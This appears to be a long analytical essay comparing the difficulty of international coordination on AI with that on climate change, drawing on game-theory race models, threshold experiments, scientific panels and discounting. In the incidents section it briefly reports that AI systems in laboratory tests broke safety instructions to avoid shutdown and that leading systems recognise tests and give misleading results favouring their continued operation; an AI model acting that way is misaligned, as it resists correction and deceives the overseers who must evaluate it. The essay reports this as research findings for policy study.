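The strongest reason to expect coordination on AI to be harder than on climate is that the country that wins an AI race may never have to compete again. The blogger act65 (2025) argues in *Why AGI is not like climate change* that overfishing and climate change both start as prisoner's dilemmas but tend to become stag hunts as the damage mounts and countries deal with one another repeatedly. A fishing fleet that cheats for long enough has nothing left to catch. AI does not run out in this way, and a lead in it may even grow with use. In the most pessimistic versions of the race, there is only one round, after which the winner is permanently secure and nobody can punish it for cheating.

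The argument about the prize implies that countries should try to win it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay on the coming decade of AI reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, wrote that an international treaty on safety "seems fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post that quotes this passage, disputes this way of thinking. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) calculates a "Tragedy Index", on which governing transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder than dealing with climate change. The index combines ratings of conditions such as the difficulty of enforcement, so it is only as reliable as those ratings, and it adds little to the argument about the prize.

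The prize is probably not as large or as lasting as this case requires. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country might need to be many steps ahead before it could dominate the others. Such a lead would be hard to keep. AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, and a rival that expected to lose for good might sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres. A leader could break away if AI began to improve itself very quickly, but progress at that speed would also make the leader more likely to lose control of the AI, and then no country would hold the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, which makes it no better than mutual restraint, even before counting any risk of catastrophe.

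They make two further changes to turn the game into a stag hunt. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because racing brings dangers besides the loss of control, including a preventive war by the side that is falling behind. They also raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because the two sides could work together on safety and would be less likely to fight. The second change is partly circular, since many of the benefits come only if cooperation succeeds, but the doubts about the prize do not depend on it.

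The race may also have more than one round. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, models it as a series of interactions between the United States and China. If that is right, each side can respond to what the other has just done, as climate negotiators can. But governments act on what they believe, and as act65 points out, they can keep racing even if the prize is not real.

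Other dangerous technologies offer much less to the country that develops them first. If racing alone is worth less than 3 even before accounting for the risk, a country does best to hold back when the others do. Mirror life is probably like this, since it may have some uses in medicine but wouldn't obviously give one country power over the rest.

### The shared interest in keeping control

The best argument that AI should be easier to coordinate on than climate change is that no government would benefit from losing control of AI. Some oil exporters and cold countries, by contrast, may think they have more to lose from climate policy than from a few degrees of warming. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has made this argument since he left Google in 2023.

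He put it cautiously at first, saying that year that "we're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat" and so "we all ought to be able to cooperate", as quoted by MIT Sloan. But on the same occasion he called the development of AI "inevitable" in a world where Google competes with Microsoft and the United States with China.

By July 2025, when Geoffrey Hinton spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, his proposal was narrower and more practical. He did not expect countries to cooperate on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or fake videos, where they target one another, according to News Sniffer's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*. But he thought they could form a network of institutions to work out how to build a highly intelligent AI "that doesn't want to get rid of people", and he compared this with Soviet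 and American cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* describes a plan in which each country would do its own research and share the results with everyone. When Hinton discussed the proposal again that December, GZERO Media (2025) presented preventing an AI takeover as one of the few aims on which governments could agree.

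Governments do say they share this aim. In July 2026, Xi called for countries to work together to keep AI under human control. But the two rivals in the race agree on how bad the catastrophe would be, at −6 for each, and they still race if one of them thinks it unlikely. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, a response to the Shanghai speech, Dong (2025) of Tsinghua University in Beijing sees a "profound paradox" behind the apparent consensus at one conference after another. A shared fear gives countries a reason to want restraint from everyone, as it does with climate change.

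Hinton's plan largely avoids this difficulty because it does not ask anyone to slow down. A country that discovers how to keep AI under control loses little by telling its rivals, and gains if their systems become safer. Sharing safety research is therefore more like developing a polio vaccine than like cutting emissions. But making a technology safer can also make countries more willing to race for it. Suppose shared research cuts all the risks in the race by two thirds, so a lone racer's risk falls from 15% to 5%. Two countries that were holding back, because each trusted the other and feared the technology, now do better by racing, which raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to about 8%. If they had been racing anyway, the same research would have cut that chance from 25% to about 8%.

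### What makes a race more dangerous

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call this side effect risk compensation, and it is one of the main results of their preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In their model, two states gradually learn more about a dangerous technology, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait or deploy what it has, choosing either a more powerful version or a safer one. Choosing power over safety improves a state's chances of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too. Safety improvements can raise the total risk when they lead states to deploy versions they would otherwise have avoided. They are more likely to lower the risk when the two states are bitter enemies, which would take big risks anyway, or when the technology is already fairly safe.

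Stafford and colleagues also find that enmity, meaning how badly each side wants to prevent the other from winning, either raises the risk of the race or has no effect on it. Suppose that, in the race between two rivals, the other side is so hostile that being left behind is worth −3 instead of 0, before counting the catastrophe. The confidence that a country needs before it can safely hold back then rises from 64% to 87%. Climate change has no real equivalent, because a tonne of CO2 from an enemy does no more harm than one from an ally. Since the two leading AI powers are strategic rivals, this is a serious reason to think that coordination on AI is harder.

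Enmity also affects which competitor is the most dangerous. A state that is far behind tends to give up, and one that is level with its rival can hope to win without cutting corners. A state that is behind but still capable can win only by cutting corners. If it hates losing enough, it will do so, and the leader may respond by taking more risks. In such a race, the danger falls if the laggard catches up. But when enmity is only moderate, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up.

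Much of this work builds on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, so each has a reason to do so even though all would prefer a safe winner. The most surprising result is that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, so openness may not make a race safer.

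*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that openness between states can raise or lower the risk of a race. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. On balance, public information makes the race less risky than secrecy does, except when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Decisive races are usually more dangerous in other respects too. The size and permanence of the prize therefore affect both how much states want to win and whether openness between them helps.

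None of these models requires the players to be reckless or misinformed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for the firm that gets there. These firms would welcome a rule that stopped them all, just as the ten countries would welcome a climate agreement that bound them all.

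### An experiment on racing

All these results assume that players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave, using paid volunteers recruited online. They paired the participants, and each one played a company developing a technology. In every round a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and immediately earned more money. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

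Unsafe choices carried a risk of losing everything, but only for the winner. A winner who had always played unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who had done so half the time faced half that risk. For players who make the same choice in every round, the 60% and 90% versions are stag hunts. If both players are always safe, each can expect 59 units. Always playing unsafe against a safe rival brings about 49 units at the 60% level and 12 at the 90% level. Against an unsafe rival, a safe player can expect 5 units, while a player who is also unsafe can expect 27 at the 60% level and 7 at the 90% level.

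The researchers preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, but among the 338 participants in the main analysis, players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both levels. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. At 10%, a level the researchers added later, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time. That difference is statistically significant but small, given that at 10% two players who both race do slightly better than two who both play safe. So the level of risk had some effect, but players in the two stag hunts mostly failed to settle on the safe outcome, even when a winner who raced was very likely to lose everything.

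Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other explanations in the data. The clearest was the rival's last move. Players were much more likely to choose unsafe development if the other player had just done so. They also report the finding that the paper's title refers to, that falling behind encouraged unsafe play and being ahead discouraged it, but the evidence for this is weaker. After rounds in which both had played safe, the effect of being ahead was just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). They had not planned either test in advance, and the results are associations, so they cannot prove that a rival's choice caused the response. Every participant also had a rival, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much safer people would have been without one. But copying the other player's last move is what one would expect in a stag hunt.

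An especially important difference from an AI race is that only a winner who had cut corners could suffer the setback in the experiment, and the other player lost nothing by it. In an AI catastrophe, the careful country would suffer along with the careless one. Experiments on climate thresholds make the whole group share a loss, but they do not involve a race. Sharing the risk in a race would remove the protection that safe players had in the experiment, which would weaken one reason to stay safe against an unsafe rival. It might also make some players more careful, because their own gamble could now ruin someone else.

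## Does it matter that the harm is hard to see in advance?

Yes, it mostly makes coordination harder on AI and engineered biology than on climate change. Scientists can measure global warming and link particular disasters to it. Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, and the first one would come too late to be useful as evidence. But good evidence is not enough, because governments have had it on climate change for decades while emissions kept growing. States seem more likely to cooperate when they know how far they can go before disaster strikes, and they don't know this for either problem.

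### Evidence before and after the fact

The scientific case for cutting emissions has grown stronger over time. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) thought the warming observed so far might still be natural. By 2007 it was more than 90% confident that humans had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. People can also feel the effects of warming. After temperatures in western Canada reached almost 50°C in June 2021, researchers concluded within little more than a week that such a heatwave would have been virtually impossible without climate change.

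Action on climate change has not kept pace with the evidence, partly because warming is gradual. The world warms by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade, far less than the temperature usually changes from one day to the next, so governments are not forced to act in any particular year.

Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of a low extinction risk than it seems, because people could only ever look back on a past in which humanity survived, however large the risks had been. Frontier AI also has a very short track record, and mirror life has none. Governments therefore have to rely on theory, laboratory tests and expert opinion, which a sceptical politician can dismiss more easily than temperature measurements.

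### The tragedy of the uncommons

In the tragedy of the commons, people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies can learn from this because it happens often. Fishers notice their catches falling and try out rules until some work. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, argues that very rare catastrophes are a distinct problem because nobody can learn from them in this way.

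Wiener gives three main reasons why people neglect such catastrophes. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and they have no such catastrophe to recall. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so the prospect of billions of deaths may move them little more than thousands would. Finally, the threat of punishment is a poor deterrent if the disaster would leave no courts to impose it.

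On this account, the case for precaution is strongest when people can't learn from experience. Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason. Doctors are uncertain about the side effects of a new medicine, but they can try it on a few volunteers and stop if something goes wrong. Wiener also warns that precautions can create new dangers. For example, a ban on research with dangerous viruses might delay a vaccine.

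Gradual warming is a tragedy of the commons, and governments have had plenty of opportunity to learn from it. The collapse of an ice sheet or a loss of control over AI would be closer to a "tragedy of the uncommons", a rare catastrophe that governments have little chance to learn from in advance. Governments can learn from everyday AI harms such as fraud, but fixing those may teach them little about a catastrophe.

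### How a known threshold changes the game

Fear of a disaster can hold an agreement together if everybody knows what would trigger it. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) shows this by adding to the usual model of climate cooperation a threshold beyond which gradual change turns into catastrophe.

In the earlier example, ten countries share an atmosphere. Each is 4 better off not cutting its emissions, although all of them gain 5 if everyone cuts. Suppose the climate will pass a tipping point unless all ten cut, and that every country then loses a further 20. If the other nine are cutting, the tenth would save 4 by dropping out but lose 20, so it cuts. If nobody else is cutting, it can't prevent the disaster alone, so it does best not to cut. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, which a treaty can solve by assuring each country that the others will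 act. After that, as Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces" the agreement.

Next, suppose that nobody knows how many countries have to cut, and that every number from one to ten is equally likely. A country that drops out now raises the chance of disaster by only 10 percentage points. Its expected loss is 2, which is less than the 4 it saves, so it drops out whatever the others do. All ten countries reason the same way, and each loses 20 when it could have gained 5. This can happen even if they all foresee the disaster.

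A little uncertainty about the number does not stop countries from cutting. If it is equally likely to be seven, eight, nine or ten, dropping out adds 25 percentage points to the risk, an expected loss of 5, so each country still cuts as long as the others do. With m equally likely values, counting down from ten, the expected loss is 20/m, which is more than 4 only if m is below 5. When m is below 5, countries need only coordinate, but when it is above 5 they are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

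Uncertainty about the size of the disaster matters much less than uncertainty about the threshold. If each country would lose either 10 or 30, with equal odds, its expected loss is 20, so it would act as if the loss were certain to be 20. The average size does matter. At a loss of 3, a country would drop out even if it knew the threshold exactly, but at a loss of 1,000, it would cut even if the threshold could be anywhere from one to ten, because a 10-point rise in the risk would add 100 to its expected loss.

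This last case offers some hope for existential risks, since extinction is about as large a loss as there can be. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from climate change could be infinite. Barrett reasons that, if so, every country should want to put its economy on a "climate war" footing whatever the others did, and no treaty would be necessary. Governments do not behave like this. They may not believe that their own restraint changes the odds by much, or, as Wiener's account suggests, they may not treat extinction as vastly worse than an ordinary disaster.

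### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how uncertainty about a threshold affects cooperation. They had 500 students in Germany play for real money in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15. The players announced non-binding pledges before contributing. In theory, groups facing these payoffs should cooperate if the range of possible thresholds is less than about 16 chips wide.

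| Chips needed to avoid disaster | Groups that made sure of avoiding it | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed where the theory predicted it would. In the narrowest range, all but six groups guaranteed their safety, and those six still had at least a 30% chance of it. When the range doubled from 10 chips to 20, every group failed. Trust also broke down, as most players in the widest range gave less than they had promised.

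Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a similar game in which Barrett and Dannenberg let players review one another's pledges, as governments do under the Paris Agreement. The players set higher goals and pledged more, but contributed barely more than players did without the review.

These students decided only once, but governments meet repeatedly. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) gave groups of six players ten rounds. Each player started with €40, could contribute €0, €2 or €4 per round, and lost 90% of the remaining money if the group's total contributions fell short of a threshold. When groups knew the threshold was €120, all ten reached it. When the threshold was equally likely to be anything from €0 to €240, in steps of €20, groups contributed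 €101 on average, and two of ten reached €120.

In a third version, the players did not know the odds. One participant, alone in another room, had distributed 52 balls among the possible thresholds without being told why, and the experimenters did not know the result either. Contributions averaged €83 and no group reached €120. The further drop from the version with known odds may be due to chance, because it was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for groups' early proposals and contributions. Group totals ranged from €26 to €118, and groups that started generously tended to continue. The least generous group of all contributed €6 in the first round, and the most generous of those that did not know the odds contributed €14. Proposals, which cost nothing, predicted what a group would do much less well than its first-round contributions did.

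A warning partway through might help a group that starts out unsure where the threshold lies. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this on 240 people at an Australian university, using almost the same ten-round game in dollars. In the sixth round, some groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed, either to between $84 and $156 or to between $108 and $132. Groups that knew the threshold throughout had an average 90% chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 42% for groups that never learned more than the full range. The average was 38% for groups warned with the wider of the two new ranges and 61% for those warned with the narrower one.

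The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The improvement from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant (p = 0.162), but with only ten groups per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers also tested the groups with a known threshold last, instead of assigning people to them at random, so comparisons with the 90% figure are slightly less reliable.

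Uncertainty hurt cooperation in this game less than the fall from 90% to 42% suggests. When the threshold could be as high as $240, a group could rule out disaster only by contributing everything it had. Its best joint plan was to contribute about $107 and accept a 44% chance of success. Groups contributed $101, so they cooperated almost as well as they could have, and most of the remaining danger was too expensive to be worth removing.

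The groups did much worse with the warnings. After the precise warning, $22 from each player would have guaranteed safety and left each with $18. Players gave a little under $21 on average, and only two of the ten groups paid enough to guarantee safety. Most aimed for the middle of the range, which leaves an even chance of disaster, although the safe end would have cost them very little more. If governments behave the same way, better information about a threshold may lead them to do slightly less than is needed for safety.

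### Where is the threshold for AI or a pathogen?

Climate negotiators argue about 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, but they at least agree on what they are measuring. As Hurlstone and colleagues point out, neither figure is a known physical threshold, and scientists cannot say exactly at what temperature an ice sheet would begin an unstoppable collapse. Negotiators chose these figures partly because they needed a common target.

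AI researchers disagree about which measure to use for a danger threshold. The danger might depend on how much compute goes into a system, whether it can carry out AI research without people, or how much control its users hand over to it. Some experts doubt any such threshold exists. AI therefore resembles the game in which players did not know the odds, except that those players at least knew the relevant measure was money.

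Governments can still choose a threshold for convenience. European Union law places extra duties on the makers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A shared number makes it easier to agree on who must do what, but a model does not suddenly change at 10²⁵ operations. A company that went slightly past an agreed limit would get a better system for a small and unknown increase in risk. Fear of a sudden disaster would not keep companies below the limit, so governments would have to enforce it.

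For some biological risks, it is much clearer where the danger begins. Staying safe from mirror life may require every country to refrain from creating it, which resembles the version of the ten-country game in which all ten knew that everyone had to cut. Research on natural pathogens is harder to separate into safe and dangerous work, because the same experiment may both help to prepare a vaccine and show how to make a virus more contagious.

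The threshold experiments don't include a race, so their results also fit climate change better than AI. In a race, uncertainty about the threshold gives a government one more reason to think another step will probably be safe.

### Do smaller incidents work as warnings?

Many people hope that a limited disaster will frighten governments into action before a complete one happens. The ozone layer is an encouraging precedent. The hole over Antarctica surprised almost everyone in 1985, researchers traced it to CFCs within about two years, and governments then repeatedly tightened the Montreal Protocol. The damage was obvious, the cause was soon beyond serious dispute, and there was still time to repair it.

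AI has already produced several kinds of incidents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created, links chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs to severe mental health crises, including deaths. Criminals have used AI in cyberattacks. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it can hack into software.

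When the panel's report came out in July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait", according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-chairs the panel, said the world could no longer claim it didn't know. But the incidents of early 2026 did not persuade the American or Chinese government to give up the race, though a larger incident might.

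Security incidents may encourage racing. A model that can break into well-defended networks alarms the people who run them, but an intelligence service may also see what it would lack if a rival had such a model first. Climate disasters do not have this effect, because a heatwave does not give anyone a new reason to want more coal.

Most AI incidents also differ in kind from the catastrophe people fear. Someone who thinks a loss of control is far-fetched can treat a harmful chatbot as a faulty product that needs fixing. Laboratory tests come closer to the real danger, but they may become less reliable as AI improves. The panel warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and can give misleading results that favour their continued operation, a problem climate scientists don't have when they measure carbon dioxide.

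COVID-19 was a warning of sorts about engineered biology. It killed about 15 million people in its first two years, by the World Health Organization's estimate, but governments still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, and the two answers call for different precautions. In 2025, an expert group convened by the organisation concluded that most of the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that China had not shared the information needed to settle the question. Even an enormous disaster may therefore fail to unite governments if they can't agree on its cause.

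Warnings can also come too late. Barrett and Dannenberg note that the signs of an approaching climate tipping point may appear when few options remain besides adapting. Engineers could in principle switch off a dangerous AI system much faster than anyone could cool the planet, so a late warning might still be useful. But a late warning would be useless if the AI system had already escaped human control, or if a contagious organism had already spread.

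### Public opinion

Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public usually worries more about familiar dangers. AI does not clearly fit this pattern. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of AI experts. That question was not about extinction, but in a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. Perhaps the public worries because decades of films about murderous machines have provided vivid examples, even though there are no historical ones.

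Public support for climate action is also very broad. In a study published in 2024, Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 89% wanted their governments to do more and 69% would give 1% of their income every month to help. Polls on AI mostly measure unease and rarely measure what people would give up for safety, so they can't show whether the public would accept a similar sacrifice.

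In the United States, worry about AI is much less partisan than worry about climate change. Pew found in 2022 that 78% of Democrats but only 23% of Republicans considered climate change a major threat to the country. In 2025, about half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI. This makes it easier for American politicians to support an agreement on AI than one on climate. That advantage may not last, because the two parties were also much closer on the environment in the early 1990s, before climate policies began to threaten particular industries.

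Climate change gives little reason to think public concern alone will be enough. Large majorities have wanted stronger action for years without getting policies that match the Paris goals. People can worry about a problem and still vote based on the cost of living.

### Scientific panels

Voters and ministers depend on experts to describe dangers they cannot see. Climate change has had the IPCC since 1988. The IPCC's recent assessment of climate science drew on 14,000 papers and had 234 authors from 66 countries, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). AI now has two rough equivalents: the International AI Safety Report, which governments launched at a summit in Britain in 2023, and the UN panel, which published its preliminary report in July 2026.

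| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Climate science, impacts and possible responses | Risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
| Role of governments | Nominate authors and approve the main summaries line by line | Nominate advisers but do not approve the text | Created the panel but do not approve the text |
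| Speed | A full assessment every five to seven years | An interim report after six months, then full reports in 2025 and 2026 | A report every year, with short briefs in between |
| Expert agreement | Near-unanimous that humans are warming the planet | In 2024, none on how likely extreme risks are | "Broad consensus", but members need not endorse every point |

The largest difference is how much the experts agree. Climate scientists still debate how sensitive the climate is, but almost none dispute the basic cause of warming or its direction. According to The Independent's *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*, the interim AI report, which involved experts from 30 countries, found no general agreement even about what AI systems could already do, let alone how likely we are to lose control of them. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median AI researcher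 gave about a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, but many said 10% or more and many others said close to zero.

The UN panel's 40 members did agree that no reliable method exists for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. People can accept this finding while disagreeing about how likely a catastrophe is. It gives governments a reason for caution but no common estimate of the risk, and a country's estimate largely determines whether it prefers restraint to racing.

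Some critics think the panel agreed too readily. Its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, but an article in Tech Policy Press argues that the report smooths over the disagreements among its 40 experts from different fields. Ressa has described the approach as deliberately cautious, with findings included only if they had broad scientific support. That protects the panel from charges of alarmism, but it may also leave out the extreme risks, because the evidence on them is thinnest and opinions differ most.

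Ho and colleagues anticipated these problems in 2023, warning that an IPCC for AI would have little established research to draw on and no mature discipline to protect it from political pressure. They added that the pace of change might call for smaller, less formal panels. Speed is essential. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow more than a thousandfold during a six-year assessment like the IPCC's.

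Annual reports help, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI still describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report*, its next report should inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

The AI panels' faster process also secures less commitment from governments. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so even oil exporters have formally accepted that people are warming the planet, and their negotiators cannot easily deny it afterwards. The UN AI panel's members serve three-year terms and are independent of governments and companies, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. They can write what they think without waiting for permission, but no government has committed itself to their findings.

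## Do shorter timescales help or hurt?

A catastrophe that could come within a few years gives today's leaders more reason to act than one that falls mainly on their great-grandchildren. But it also leaves them less time to reach an agreement, and the rewards of AI could come about as soon as the dangers. If current forecasts are even roughly right, the lack of time probably matters more than the stronger reason to act.

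### Passing the cost on

An extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes most of its warming within about a decade, but the warming then lasts for centuries. Roughly a quarter of the CO2 from fossil fuels stays in the air for thousands of years, and sea levels respond even more slowly. Most of the benefit of today's emissions cuts therefore goes to people not yet born.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls the result intergenerational "buck-passing". *A Perfect Moral Storm* (Gardiner 2006) imagines generations that never overlap and care only about what happens in their own time. Nearly all of them would be better off if every generation limited its pollution. But the first generation would make a sacrifice and gain nothing, because no earlier generation can cut pollution for its sake, so it keeps polluting. The next generation inherits the damage and faces the same choice. People in 2126 can't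 offer people in 2026 favours or threaten to withdraw them, as two neighbours in a prisoner's dilemma could. Gardiner's later essay *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future* treats buck-passing as one of the main causes of inaction on climate, along with others such as the power of fossil fuel companies.

Real generations overlap, and most people care about their grandchildren, so the problem is milder than this. Experiments give some idea of how much milder.

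### Paying for oak trees

*Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet, 2013) describes a game much like the ten-round threshold experiments, again with groups of six players who started with €40 each. If a group put €120 into a fund for climate publicity, each player earned a further €45. If it fell short, the group had a 90% chance of losing that bonus. The researchers varied what happened to the bonus, and *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) reports the results.

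| What happened to the bonus | Groups that reached €120 | Average group contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Players received it the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Players received it seven weeks later | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| The researchers spent it on planting oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

The oak-tree version changed who benefited as well as when. When the bonus came the next day, the game was a stag hunt: a player left with €65 if everyone in the group gave €20, compared with about €44.50 on average if nobody gave anything. With the trees, a player who gave €20 left with €20 instead of €40, so the only reason to give was concern for other people. The seven-week version changed only the delay, but there were just ten groups in each version, so the difference between seven successes and four could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that people give less when strangers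 benefit than that they give less when they have to wait.

Players still gave more than €9 each towards the trees, when purely selfish players would have given nothing, and one group reached €116. Jacquet sees promise in this because the players were anonymous and could not reward or punish one another.

Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, repeated the experiment with 180 people at an Australian university. Nine of ten groups succeeded when players received the bonus the next day, compared with two of ten when it paid for planting trees. In a third version, the bonus again paid for trees, but players first read short texts about their own mortality, the helplessness of future generations and the sacrifices of soldiers in the Second World War. Seven of those ten groups succeeded. This is encouraging,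 but the texts also told players plainly what they ought to do, and a government would have to keep voters in the same frame of mind for decades.

### Leaving something for the next group

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues gave a group of five players a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

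About 68% of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Even so, the first group left only four of the 18 pools intact for a second group, and no pool reached a fourth. In most cases, a minority of greedy players had emptied the pool.

The researchers then had each group vote, with every member taking the median amount proposed. All 20 pools in this version survived until the game ended. To see why voting helps so much, suppose that every player wants either 10 units or 20. Without a vote, the pool survives only if all five players want 10. If 68% of people do, that happens 15% of the time. With a vote, only three of the five need to want 10, which happens 81% of the time. Voting also raised the share of moderate players to 88%, perhaps because they no longer feared that others would take advantage of them. At that level, the pool survives 99% of the time.

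In another version, the vote bound only three of the five players. When Hauser and colleagues ran simulations based on players' decisions, 84% of pools survived 15 groups under full voting, but only 1.5% survived when two players could ignore the vote. They compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol. Most people may be willing to provide for the future, but a country's voters can bind only their own country.

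### A harm in five years and a harm in a hundred

Economists usually give a future harm less weight than a present one. At a discount rate of r, a harm in t years counts for 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of its full size. At 3% a year, a harm in 100 years counts for about 5%, and a harm in 5 years for about 86%.

How soon the benefit arrives can determine whether an agreement is worth making. In the earlier example of ten countries that share an atmosphere, each pays 5 to cut its emissions and receives 10 if everyone cuts. If the benefit arrives in a century, it is worth only about 0.5 today, so even a perfectly enforced agreement would leave the people who signed it worse off. The agreement is worth making only if the benefit arrives within about 23 years. If it arrives in five, it is worth 8.6, and all ten countries should want an agreement, though each would still prefer to let the others pay.

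A near danger also makes the choice of discount rate, which economists have debated for decades in climate policy, less important. Raising the rate from 1% to 5% cuts the weight of a harm in 100 years from 37% to less than 1%, but cuts the weight of a harm in five years only from 95% to 78%.

An AI catastrophe in the near future could kill the people who run governments and AI companies, and their children, so they would not need special concern for future generations to want to prevent it. In this respect, AI is clearly an easier problem than climate change, provided that they believe the danger is real and near.

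### A near prize

Shorter timescales help most when a policy costs something now and prevents harm later, as emissions cuts do. They help much less in a race, where the gain and the harm may arrive together. In the race between two rivals, a country that could trust its rival to hold back still did better by racing as long as the risk of catastrophe was below 10%. If the prize and the catastrophe are both five years away, discounting shrinks both to 86% of their value, so the cut-off is still 10%. A near danger is a stronger reason not to chase this year's AI revenues, because they arrive before the harm.

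Competitors can also become more reckless when the prize is near. In the model in *To regulate or not* (Santos and Lenaerts, 2019), developers who ignore safety are bound to win if AI supremacy is achievable in the short term, which harms everyone else. The numbers in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which builds on the same kind of model, show why the length of the race matters. Winning is worth 10,000, ordinary progress is worth 4 per round, and safety precautions subtract 1. If the finish is 100 rounds away, the prize averages 100 per round, 25 times as much as ordinary progress. If it is a million rounds away, the prize averages 0.01 per round, and developers care mainly about doing well in each round. Santos and Lenaerts find that in a long race, regulators may sometimes even need to encourage risk-taking.

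### From warning to treaty

Governments have usually taken more than a decade to turn a scientific warning into binding rules. The last column below shows when binding rules on AI would arrive if they took equally long, counting from 2023, when hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

| Problem | Early scientific warning | Binding treaty agreed | In force | Years from warning to agreement | Same wait from 2023 |
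|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | 1974, Molina and Rowland's paper on CFCs | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 1989 | 13 | 2036 |
| Climate change | 1979, US National Academy of Sciences report on CO2 | 1997, Kyoto Protocol | 2005 | 18 | 2041 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1945, Franck Report by atomic scientists in Chicago | 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | 23 | 2046 |

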